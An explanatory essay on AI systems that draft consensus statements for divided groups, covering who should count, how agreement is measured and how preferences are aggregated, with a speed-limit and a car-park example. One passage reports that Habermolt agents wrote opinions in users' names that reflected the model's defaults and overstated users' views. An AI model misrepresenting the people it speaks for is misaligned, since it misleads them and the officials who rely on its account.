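# Whose values an AI system should express when it writes one statement for a divided group

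## Writing one statement for people who disagree

A group statement is a text that expresses a group's position. Committees, juries and party conferences have long produced such texts, usually slowly and with a chair or drafter deciding what to include. Since 2022, researchers have built systems in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, drafts the statement. People write their views on a question, and the system returns a paragraph meant to represent all of them. If that paragraph is presented as something the group agrees on, it is a consensus statement.

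Any single statement written for a divided group will suit some members better than others. Someone therefore has to decide who counts as part of the group, what agreement requires, and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. The people who build the system often make these decisions before anyone starts writing.

### Three opinions about speed limits

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) give an example from the system they built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They picked the example at random from the statements the system had written for three people on a question that divided their group. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads.

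One contributor (a person whose written opinion goes into the system) thought the higher speed limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced to prevent accidents. Another answered yes outright, saying that fast driving pollutes more and hardly shortens the average journey, and that lower limits would save fuel, keep tyre particles out of the environment and cut road deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and was glad of the reduced ones around local schools and parks.

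The model's statement, written as "we", says speed limits are "currently appropriate". It calls for stricter enforcement, particularly where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for more education about how driving too fast affects things like fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement best represents the person who was content with the limits. It opens with their verdict and mentions schools, as they did, though as places for enforcement. From the person who wanted lower limits in towns, it includes the approval of the higher limits and the call for enforcement, but omits the only change to the limits they asked for. It represents the person who answered yes least well, because it reverses their answer. It keeps their points about fuel and pollution, but as reasons for driver education, which nobody had proposed, and omits their points about deaths, tyre particles and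 journey times.

A better statement was arguably possible. Two of the three people wanted at least some speed limits lowered, and the third approved of low limits around schools and parks. All three might have signed a statement that kept the limit on fast roads and lowered it where people walk, but that is a guess. Bakker and colleagues print no ratings beside this example, so we also can't tell how much the person who answered yes minded the result. Still, the paragraph, though moderate in tone and easy to read, leaves out a change that most of the group wanted.

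### What kind of text this is

The task is to write one statement that a particular group of people will agree with as far as possible, given a question and their written opinions on it. The statement's success depends on what those people think of it.

A summary, unlike a group statement, is judged by its accuracy. A summary of the speed-limit opinions would report that two people wanted some or all limits lowered and one was content. All three could accept that summary as accurate and still disagree about the limits. A group statement has to go back to its contributors, but Bakker and colleagues point out that in earlier research on summarising opinions, mostly reviews of products, restaurants or films, outsiders judged the summaries and the reviewers never saw them.

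Compromise is closer. In a compromise, people give something up to get something, and they can accept the terms while still thinking them wrong. A group statement can record such a bargain, but it can also express something that everyone believed from the start. On about half of the questions in the main 2022 evaluation, the whole group was already on the same side. The distinction between compromise and shared belief is even less clear in the 2022 system's successor, the Habermas Machine, which is named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas and was built to find "common ground". *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses that term to cover propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. Such acceptance is much weaker than the "we believe" that begins many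 of the statements.

A majority report openly gives the view of the larger side. Some of the 2022 statements come close to being majority reports but aren't presented as such. In one group of four, three people opposed banning smoking in the home and one supported it. The system's statement supported a ban in public places and opposed one in the home. Two people strongly agreed with the statement, one somewhat agreed, and the person who wanted the home ban somewhat disagreed. The statement gave the majority's answer to the researchers' question, and someone who read only the statement would not learn that anyone had dissented.

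The rival drafts for the same group complicate the matter. One proposed an apparent compromise, a ban only where children are present, but all four people rated it lower than the statement above, including the person who wanted the full ban. Another draft backed the full ban, and only that person agreed with it.

Persuasion starts from a conclusion and tries to move the reader towards it. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model towards any opinion, and its statements do depend on what the group writes. People whose opinions the researchers had silently left out agreed with the statements less. But a statement may still persuade people even if that is not its aim. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Habermas Machine, found that participants' views often moved towards a shared position afterwards.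 A high agreement rating alone therefore does not show whether the statement matched someone's existing opinion or changed it.

### How the systems work

Both systems collect opinions, write several drafts, estimate how each contributor would respond to each draft, and use those estimates to choose one. The Habermas Machine then asks for criticism and repeats the process.

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups of four or five, to train and evaluate their 2022 system. The questions were mostly about policy, in the form "Should we...?". The team wrote 152 of them, used a language model to extend the list to 3,500, and removed those that seemed likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers, which left 2,922. To record their starting views, participants first rated a blunt position statement, such as one in favour of lowering the speed limit.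 They then had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words.

The team gave the question and the opinions to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The instructions described a citizens' jury that had reached a consensus "after a good debate", although the contributors had never spoken to one another, and the model continued the text. To improve the drafts, the team fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on earlier statements that participants had rated as high in quality. They ignored agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the drafts to take different positions. For each group, the system produced 16 candidate statements, shuffling the order of the opinions each time.

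A second model, the agreement predictor (the papers call it a reward model), then scored the candidates. It takes the question, one contributor's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a number that estimates how far that contributor would agree with the statement. It learned to do this from 10,434 pairs of statements that the same participant had rated more than one point apart on a seven-point scale. For five contributors and 16 candidates, it makes 80 estimates while the group waits. Because the written opinion is the predictor's only information about a contributor, someone who wrote a hurried or clumsy one has no other way to make their preferences known before a statement is selected.

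The combination rule uses these estimates to choose one statement. In the main version of the 2022 system, it averages the estimates for each candidate across the group and picks the candidate with the highest average. Participants then rated that statement, along with statements from rival systems, for agreement and quality.

This procedure does not require the winning statement to blend the opinions. One person's paragraph can become the group's statement if the predictor scores it well enough on everyone's behalf. For example, five people answered a question about whether the government should subsidise house prices, four of them in favour to some degree and one flatly against. The system chose a statement that opens with a sentence in favour and then repeats one contributor's entire opinion word for word, including the "I" and the remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle".

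The Habermas Machine keeps the drafting model and the predictor but can draw more candidates, such as 32. It converts the predicted scores into a ranking of the candidates for each contributor, then applies the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the candidate that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call this a simulated election. They prefer rankings because averaging scores assumes that the strength of one person's feeling can be weighed directly against another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

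After the simulated votes, contributors rank a few of the statements themselves, and the one with the best combined ranking goes back to the group. Each person writes a critique of it. The system then writes new drafts based on the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the group ranks them. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the winning revision. People therefore choose the final text, but only from the drafts that the models give them. In the experiments, this process took about 15 minutes per question and included one round of critiques, though the design would allow more.

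### How the statements fared

Most of the headline figures are win rates, the share of comparisons that the system's statement won. The figure for human mediators comes from *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's account of the 2024 study.

| Source | The system's statement against | Share in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues, 2022 | Chinchilla with instructions only | 82% |
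| Bakker and colleagues, 2022 | Chinchilla with instructions and three examples | 80% |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2022 | Other members' opinions, average against average | 78% |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2022 | Other members' opinions, best-liked against best-liked | 65% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, on the 2024 study | Statements by human mediators | 56% |

The two figures for prompted models come from an experiment with 224 people. In about four out of five groups, excluding ties, average agreement was higher with the trained system's statements than with the prompted model's. These are shares of groups, so they don't mean that 80% of people agreed with a statement. The comparison was with a 2022 model, so it doesn't show how a current chatbot would do with the same opinions and a careful prompt. One later result favours special training, however. Tessler and colleagues reported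 in 2026 that the small, now dated predictor inside the Habermas Machine forecast people's preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model did.

It is less clear which part of the design contributes most. In the 2022 system, on topics like those in the training data, fine-tuning the drafting model produced about three times the further gain from choosing among 16 drafts. On unfamiliar topics the two gains were much closer. By contrast, when the researchers removed components of the Habermas Machine one at a time, removing the simulated election had the largest effect. The two systems differ enough that these findings need not conflict, but a builder could not safely drop either part based on them.

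The comparison with human opinions is easy to overrate. As Bakker and colleagues acknowledge, participants wrote those opinions to say what they thought, not to win anyone over. A text written to please four people would naturally please them more than the average opinion of a stranger. The 65% figure is more informative because it compares each person's favourite of three statements from the system with their favourite of the other three members' opinions. On unfamiliar topics, the figure fell to just under 60%.

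The 2024 study added a comparison with people who were trying to write for the group. Its 5,734 participants found the machine's statements more informative, clearer and less biased than the mediators'. But the 56% preference for the machine's statements is not far from an even split, and the mediators were "humans playing the role of mediator", as the 2026 paper puts it, so the figure is weak evidence of how the system would compare with experienced professionals. The system was more clearly ahead on speed, taking seconds where the human mediators needed several minutes. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the machine's statements presented the majority's position better, with no significant difference in how well they included the minority's.

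Groups were less divided after mediation by the machine, but not after discussion without a mediator. People approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and the extra time and effort they had put in did not explain the difference. The critiques also gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to match the UK population and found similar results.

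### Where the value choices enter

None of these results shows whose values the statement should express, because the researchers decided that before each experiment. The speed-limit case shows the choices most clearly.

Three people wrote opinions, but the statement would also affect children who walk to school, people who live beside a main road and delivery drivers if anyone acted on it. These people may have standing, which is a claim to have their views counted whether or not they contributed. Someone should decide whether they do before any model runs, because the software treats the opinions it receives as those of the whole group.

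The 2022 experiments asked contributors to rate their agreement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". But the person who wanted lower limits might reject the statement as a description of their own view and still accept it as a fair starting point for the next meeting. A system trained on whether people think a statement describes their view could learn to write rather different paragraphs from one trained on whether they think it is a fair starting point.

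The combination rule matters whenever different drafts please different people. Suppose one draft delights the two contributors who are happy with the fast roads and annoys the person who answered yes, while another leaves all three lukewarm. An average may well favour the first draft, but a rule that ranks drafts first by how satisfied the least satisfied person is will favour the second.

However, a rule can select only from the drafts it is given. If none of the 16 candidates proposed lower limits in towns, that option was gone before the scoring began. The builders of the Habermas Machine took no steps to make its candidates representative beyond ruling out exact duplicates. The predictor can also be wrong. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a model of this kind may misjudge people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, and counting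 the predicted votes fairly does not correct those errors.

Whoever receives the statement makes the last choice, which is how to use it. Bakker and colleagues foresaw that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify an action that nothing else would justify. The 2026 paper treats the machine's output as a proposal for people to criticise, amend or reject. The speed-limit statement does no harm as the product of an hour's paid exercise, but a council that printed it as the view of local residents would be citing them against a change that two of the three had asked for.

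## Who counts as part of the group

Suppose a town council owns a car park and wants to know whether the neighbourhood would accept a block of 40 flats on it. The council asks people in the surrounding streets, thirty reply, and a language model turns the replies into one statement. Twenty oppose the flats, mostly because of parking and lost daylight, and ten support them. The 80 or so people who would live in the flats write nothing, because nobody knows yet who they are.

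The thirty contributors want the statement to match what they wrote. They also represent everyone in the surrounding streets, but their views may not be typical, since people with a free evening and a strong objection are more likely to reply. The future tenants have a stake but are not among the contributors, and neither are the commuters who use the car park. All of these people may have a claim to be counted as part of the group.

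Other parties have an interest in the text but no standing. The council commissioned it, chose the question and probably hopes for an answer it can act on. Readers, such as councillors and the local paper, need to know who "we" refers to. The company that developed the model has no obvious standing in a dispute about a car park, but it sets rules for what the model will write, so it can soften or remove an opinion that everyone in the neighbourhood would have been content to print.

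The most familiar of these problems is that the contributors may not match the population. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine learned from 2,110 people in the UK, whom they recruited through a crowdsourcing platform without selecting them to match the country. Based on what participants reported about themselves, the sample was reasonably representative, except that too few were over 65. A representative sample gave similar results, but Tessler and colleagues still want tests on particular subgroups. For real policy questions, they also want recruitment that reaches people with little technical skill or a different first language.

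Larger groups would narrow the gap. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and then across the clusters. If that worked, the council could hear from the whole neighbourhood instead of thirty people, but it still wouldn't hear from the future tenants.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

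*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions that are easy to confuse. Standing is the decision about who or what belongs to the group whose values count. Measurement is how each member's values are identified, and aggregation is how those values are combined into one view. The paper is about AI systems that would act on the ethical views of society as a whole, a much bigger task than drafting a paragraph, but the same three decisions apply to the paragraph. The council settles standing when it chooses which streets to write to. Measurement consists of the written opinions and the agreement predictor, and aggregation is done by the combination rule.

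Even when everyone agrees that someone belongs to the group, measuring their values can go wrong. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either could be said to reflect her true view. Similarly, a resident might write against the flats while hoping that his daughter can afford to live nearby, and an opinion given in ten minutes may include only one of these concerns.

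Baum's main claim is that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. The answer depends on these decisions, and designers have to make them at the start rather than leave them to the system, because any procedure for deciding who counts already needs participants. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, the council could ask its thirty contributors whether future tenants should count, but twenty of them have a reason to say no.

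I don't think it follows that every boundary is as good as any other, and Baum doesn't argue that it does.

### The effect of leaving people out

Bakker and colleagues measured how people rate a group statement written without their opinions. They wanted to check that their system hadn't just learned to write agreeable paragraphs that would please anybody; they weren't studying fairness. For some statements, they gave the model only three or four of the opinions from a group of five, then had all five people rate the result without telling them that any opinions had been left out. If the model was using the opinions, the people whose opinions were left out should agree less with the statement.

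The people the researchers had included agreed with the statements more than the people they had left out. The gap between the two groups' median agreement with each statement averaged 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true gap) from 0.21 to 0.73. For ratings of quality, the gap was only 0.10, and the interval, from -0.05 to 0.25, included zero.

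An opinion that goes into the system pulls the text towards its writer's view by about half a step on the scale. This modest effect probably understates what a missing group could lose. Many groups were undivided, so a person whose opinion was missing may well have had an ally among those who remained, and the future tenants may not have one. Bakker and colleagues also suspect that their participants, who all came from one UK crowd-sourcing pool, were alike enough to raise agreement generally.

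The participants didn't know whose opinions the model had received, so resentment at being ignored can't explain any of the 0.47 points. The experiment didn't measure how people would rate a statement after learning that it had been written without their opinions.

People whose views the model never saw rated the quality of the text about as highly as everyone else did. This result is the more awkward one for a council, because readers can tell little from the text about whether someone was left out. They have to ask for the list of contributors.

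### Affected or subjected

The experiment doesn't show whom to invite. Political philosophers have two main principles for deciding this, and the older is the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, define it as the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, and trace it to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code.

Robert Goodin, one of its strongest defenders, explains in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) why electorates have usually been defined by territory. People used to have their most frequent, varied and predictable dealings with those who lived nearby, so a territorial boundary roughly enclosed the people a decision would affect. Now that people regularly affect others far away, Goodin argues, the same reasoning supports giving distant people a vote. The council's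 choice of "the surrounding streets" is also a proximity rule. It includes the neighbours whose daylight is at stake but leaves out people elsewhere who hope to move in.

The usual objection to the principle is that it would include nearly everyone. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he was troubled when a friend in Latin America said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. Goodin accepts this consequence. According to Fung and Gray, he would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

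Warren's less drastic reply, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), is that only effects on a person's essential interests create a claim. These are interests in developing one's abilities and in governing one's own life together with others. Shelter therefore counts for a great deal, while missing a new film because the cinema is full counts for almost nothing. The claim grows with the effect, and it can be met through a vote, but also through advocacy groups, public argument or legal standing.

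Warren uses the same idea to answer an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice affects all the suitors, but it is an essential one in the life of the person they want to marry, so a principle meant to protect self-government can't justify giving the choice to others. I find this convincing, but someone still has to decide which interests are essential, and that is much of what people argue about in a planning dispute.

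The rival all-subjected principle gives a say to the people a decision binds. A government can force people to obey its laws, so those people should help to make them. This principle seems to produce a shorter and clearer list of who counts.

Warren objects that the list omits people who need a say. A decision in one country can gravely harm people in another who aren't bound by its laws, and even powerful states no longer control everything that matters to their own citizens' self-government. A defender can answer that people may have a grievance about a decision without having a claim to take part in it. Fung and Gray attribute a view of this sort to the political philosopher Anna Stilz, on which some apparent failures of inclusion are really violations of basic rights. People downstream of a polluting country can demand clean water without demanding a vote in its elections. This answer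 works well where the right is clear, but less well for someone who can't find a home because a town keeps refusing to build, since it is hard to name the right that any single refusal violates.

Writers also disagree about what subjection means. Andrić (2020) considered two readings, that the law binds a person or that it coerces them, and argued that each gives the wrong result in some cases, such as when one country's authorities assist another's. He has since defended the principle on different grounds in Bowman's collection. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle may work best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. Being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it. Goodin adds that the all-subjected principle would itself greatly extend the vote, contrary to the hopes of people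 who adopt it to keep the electorate as it is.

### The people who would live in the flats

Applied strictly, the all-subjected principle gives an odd result for the car park. A decision not to build binds the council and its builders but requires nothing of the neighbours, so the neighbours would have no more standing than the future tenants. A looser version would count everyone who lives under the council's authority. That would include the neighbours and any future tenant who already lives in the town, but exclude one who lives two miles away in the next town, even though where they live now has little to do with how much they need a flat.

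The all-affected principle handles the case better, once somebody has decided what kind of effect counts. Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or only possibly affected. Actual effects are a poor test here because nobody can list them until after the decision, and if the council refuses, the people who would have moved in may never find out. Counting possible effects would include anyone who might one day rent in the town. Probable effects are a more usable test because they pick out the people on the council's housing waiting list and others now looking for a flat of that size and price. This test can also exclude residents on the far side of town who would never notice the building, since they have little claim to a say in the statement.

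Many of the people who will be tenants in fifty years have not been born. Gustaf Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, proposes "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that the problem arises. He argues, against what he takes to be the received view, that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, except those already covered by our ordinary concern for close descendants. The first tenants are almost all alive, and some have already filled in a form, so the council does not need to settle that dispute.

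An AI system that counts future tenants as part of the group still has to measure their views. When people can't speak for themselves, Baum notes, somebody else has to say what they would want, and the designer has to choose that person. People on the waiting list know what it is like to need a home but not what living in this block would be like. Tenants of a similar block have a better idea of that, but they already have somewhere to live. A housing charity could speak for both groups, but it has its own aims. I would ask people on the waiting list first, because they are the closest to the future tenants, and have the statement name them as a separate group.

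### Whether larger stakes earn more weight

Once the waiting list is in, the council has to decide how much each voice counts. Suppose the system has two drafts. Draft A rejects the flats, and draft B accepts them with a height limit and some replacement parking. On a seven-point scale, the twenty opponents would give A a 6 and B a 3, while the ten supporters would give A a 2 and B a 6. The system picks the draft with the higher weighted average,

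W = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where s is a person's score for the draft and w is that person's weight.

| Who counts, and how much | Draft A (no flats) | Draft B (flats with conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 residents, equally | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| The residents and 5 people from the waiting list, equally | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| The same, with the 5 counting double | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| The same, with the 10 opponents nearest the site also counting double | 4.40 | 4.20 |

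The five newcomers score the drafts as the supporters do. Nobody changes their mind between the first row and the last, but A's win in the first row becomes a tie, and the winner then changes twice.

Fung and Gray describe two ways to share out influence. One gives an equal vote to everyone whose interests the decision affects beyond some threshold. The other gives influence in proportion to the effect, which they call the more natural reading of the principle but harder to put into practice. Some institutions already come close to proportional influence. A school's parent-teacher association, for example, admits parents and teachers but not people who merely live nearby. Dahl worried that proportional influence would give more votes to people who pay more tax. Warren's version can avoid that, because a large tax bill need not affect an essential interest.

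The last row of the table shows a practical problem: if housing need counts double, others can argue that daylight should too, and someone has to rule on both claims. Contributors can't judge their own stakes, since each would gain by exaggerating. For a statement of this kind, I would use stakes to decide who is included, then count those people equally. The council can help the people with most to lose in other ways, such as giving them more time to write or a first look at the draft. This loses some of the appeal of proportional influence, but it leaves fewer weights for someone to manipulate.

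People can also manipulate who counts as part of the group. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers attempts to change the result an AI system gets when it aggregates society's values, in extreme cases by changing who makes up society. Baum does not treat all such manipulation as bad. A property company that signed up its own staff as "residents" would be cheating, whereas a charity that helped people on the waiting list to write in would be correcting an omission, even though both would shift the average towards draft B.

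### Contributions that deny other people's equality

One of the twenty opponents writes that the flats would bring in immigrants, and that immigrants' wishes should matter less than those of people born in the town. A system that looks for agreement has a reason to make some concession to him. A rule that protects the least satisfied person could give him the most influence of anyone in the group.

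Baum discusses the cruder remedy of excluding antisocial people altogether, as some democracies take the vote from convicted criminals. He sees the case for it. Microsoft in effect gave standing to anyone who wrote to its chatbot Tay on Twitter, and users soon taught it obscenity. But the designer must then define who is antisocial, and ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time.

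It seems better to keep the contributor in the group but refuse his demand to rank residents by birthplace. Warren bases the all-affected principle on each individual's equal moral claim to develop and govern their own life. The contributor relies on that claim when he asks the council to count his opinion, so he can't also use his opinion to cancel the claim for others. His worries about parking and daylight should count as much as his neighbours'. The statement need not make any concession to the ranking, even if that leaves him less satisfied than anyone else in the group.

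Most real contributions are harder to classify. "Local people should get the first flats" might be a disguised version of the same demand, or a view about housing priorities that many fair-minded people share. When in doubt, I would include such a view, because a wrongful exclusion is hard to detect afterwards. Bakker and colleagues could drop the questions most likely to raise the problem, but a council that has to decide what to do with a car park can't avoid the question.

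### How real projects drew the boundary

Some developers have asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The participants were recruited to resemble the country in age, gender, income and geography. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. Children and people outside the United States did not take part, although a model trained on those rules could also write a statement for a town in Kenya.

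In 2025, OpenAI surveyed a broader group, asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it intends, and changed some passages where the two disagreed. A thousand people is about five per country, far too few to represent most countries. OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on, so in both projects the developer made the final decisions after hearing from the public.

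The group is much more loosely defined on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are not there (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and then joins discussions on a schedule, writing opinions and ranking statements in the user's name. The user may not know that a discussion is taking place. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The report includes no information on how users were recruited or on their ages, countries or politics, so it is unclear which population a Habermolt statement represents. People who would never let an AI system speak for them are presumably missing.

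A person can be listed as a participant without having their views represented. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user did not make an opinion more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' opinions reflected the model's default view of a topic instead of the user's. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who sit through one may hold more unusual views to begin with.

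The developer's instructions also shaped what the agents wrote. Low and colleagues wanted a real position rather than a balanced summary, so the prompt required each agent to open with a clear claim and avoid "however" and other hedges. When users complained about an opinion, overstatement was a recurring problem. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. There were only 15 such complaints, and about half came after an email asking users to check. Nobody tested whether the ban on hedging caused the overstatement, but it is an obvious possible cause.

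Users could correct anything their agents had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, 8 revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been content with what they read, and others may never have looked. An agent that spoke for the future tenants of the car park would have a worse problem, because there would be no tenants to interview beforehand or to complain afterwards.

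## What it means for a statement to be agreeable to all

Once the council has decided whose views on the car park count, it must also decide what counts as their agreement. People use "agreeable to all" for at least six standards, which the table lists from least to most demanding. Each example is a sentence that a system might write about the flats, and it meets the standard in its own row but fails the one below.

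| Standard | Example | Why it fails the standard beneath |
|---|---|---|
| The least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible | "Build 20 flats instead of 40." | Every other draft leaves somebody unhappier, but most opponents still reject this one |
| Every opinion camp approves | "Build the flats and move the parking across the main road." | Most people on both sides approve, but a resident who uses a wheelchair can't cross the road |
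| Nobody could reasonably object | "Offer the flats to people wherever they were born." | The contributor who wants to rank residents by birthplace objects |
| Nobody objects | "Publish the daylight survey." | Some residents don't care either way |
| Everyone agrees at least somewhat | "Replace any parking that the flats remove." | The opponents would rather have a statement against the flats |
| Everyone's first choice | None in this dispute | |

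The standards are ordered by how much one person can demand of the text, but a draft can meet a stricter standard and still fail a looser one. A tired resident may let a harmful draft pass, so nobody objects even though somebody reasonably could. A person's favourite among five poor drafts may be one they disagree with. Some draft always meets the least demanding standard, even if everyone dislikes every draft.

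The idea of reasonable objection comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To judge whether a rejection is reasonable, Scanlon compares one person's reasons against a principle with any other single person's reasons against the alternatives. Many small complaints don't add up to outweigh one large one. The wheelchair user therefore has a strong case even if 29 neighbours find the new parking slightly more convenient.

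Scanlon was writing about moral principles, but his test carries over fairly well to a planning statement. It is difficult to apply because an agreement predictor estimates whether a person would agree, not whether it would be reasonable for them to refuse. Somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and a council that could dismiss its critics as unreasonable could call almost anything a consensus.

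### The argument from the word "we"

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, take it as a requirement that a consensus statement be agreeable to all, and don't defend it at length. One argument for it goes like this:

1. The statement uses the word "we".
2. "We" claims the assent of each member of the group.
3. A statement that a member rejects therefore misreports that member.

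So nobody should publish a text as the group's statement unless every member accepts it.

The first premise is true of many of these statements, but a drafter can avoid the word "we". One of the texts Blair and Larson print states only that the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger. Dropping the pronoun makes little difference if a council then prints the sentence under the heading "What residents think". Writing "most of us" does make a difference, and the twenty opponents of the flats could honestly publish a statement that began that way.

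The second premise holds for some uses of "we" and not others. "We are over eighteen" is false if one of the group is seventeen, but a substitute who never left the bench can truthfully say "we won". A court can write "we hold" over the dissent of three judges, because its readers know that it decides by majority. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *On Social Facts* (1989) that a group can even hold a view that its members don't personally hold, if they have jointly committed to upholding it as a group.

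None of this helps the car-park statement much. The thirty contributors have never met, and they haven't jointly committed to accept whatever the system writes. A reader of the local paper won't know that the software chose the text by averaging predicted scores, and will probably take "we" to mean all or nearly all residents. The premise is therefore fairly strong for texts of this kind, even though it is weak as a general claim about language.

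Whether a rejected statement misreports someone's view depends on what they object to. The speed-limit statement from 2022 misreports the view of the person who wanted lower limits, because it calls the limits "currently appropriate". If that person had objected only to the omission of a point about tyre particles, the statement would have left out part of their view without misreporting it.

The argument supports a narrower requirement than its conclusion suggests, which is that a text should not make a claim in the name of people who reject it. The text doesn't have to be anyone's favourite, and the drafter can meet the requirement by changing either the claim or who "we" refers to.

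### Holdouts, vague wording and missing agreement

A rule that needs everyone's agreement gives each person a veto. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared decision rules by two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person suffers when others decide against them. These fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of bargaining, and they climb steeply near unanimity because someone whose consent is indispensable can hold out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock recommended the rule with the lowest total cost, which will often fall short of unanimity, but they kept unanimity as the benchmark because it protects everyone from changes they don't want.

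The political scientist Douglas Rae rejected that benchmark. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), he asked which rule a person would pick if they wanted to get their way as often as possible and didn't know which side they would be on. In a group of five, where each person is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, a person gets their way under majority rule whenever at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 11 times in 16, or 69% of the time. Under unanimity, they always get their way when they oppose the proposal, but when they favour it they need all four of the others to agree, which happens 1 time in 16, so they get their way 53% of the time overall.

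Rae argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that unanimity doesn't free people from arrangements they reject, because the existing state of affairs stays in force even though nobody had to consent to it.

His calculation treats a missed improvement and an unwanted change as equally bad, which a defender of unanimity can dispute. For a group statement, the harm a veto does depends largely on what happens when no draft passes. If the council keeps asking, a veto does little harm. If it leaves the car park alone until the residents agree, an opponent can block the housing by rejecting every draft, which harms the people who would have lived there. Giving the veto only to groups above a certain size would reduce this problem.

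Unlike Rae's voters, a drafter can delete the sentence a holdout dislikes and keep the rest. After enough deletions, the text may say only that "the site should serve the whole community", which residents on both sides would accept but which wouldn't help the council. One defence of such wording is that it keeps people talking, which may be useful early in a dispute. A council that needs guidance could check for the problem by asking supporters and opponents separately what it should do to follow the statement. Opposite answers, such as "build" and "don't build", would show that the two sides agree only on the wording.

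On some questions, there may also be no informative statement that would satisfy everyone. Whether to build on the site at all may be one of them. The systems described so far return their best-scoring draft even when the group has nothing in common. This is a fault in the systems more than in the standard, which correctly implies that the council should not publish a statement written as "we". A builder could let the system report that it had found no agreed statement. Some critics would go further and deny that groups should aim for consensus at all, but a council does not have to settle that before refusing to publish a "we" that is false.

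### Agreeing on a measure, or on an answer to objections

People can agree on something definite while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), with the protection of endangered species as one example. Some people think humans have duties to other species, some worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law, and are more likely to if it doesn't state which reason is correct.

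For the car park, this suggests a statement such as "any flats should come with as many public parking spaces as the site has now". Opponents might accept it because they need somewhere to park, and supporters because it removes the main obstacle to building. Adding either reason to the statement would lose some signatures.

The 2022 system worked against this kind of agreement. Bakker and colleagues told participants that a high-quality statement should justify its position. The drafting model learned from highly rated statements, so its training favored giving reasons, and each reason is another thing someone might reject. But if the statement leaves reasons out, a contributor who cares mostly about the reason may feel ignored.

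Sunstein also noticed the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstraction such as equality and disagree about what it requires. A constitution can work this way because courts will interpret it later, but only the council that commissioned the car-park statement will interpret it.

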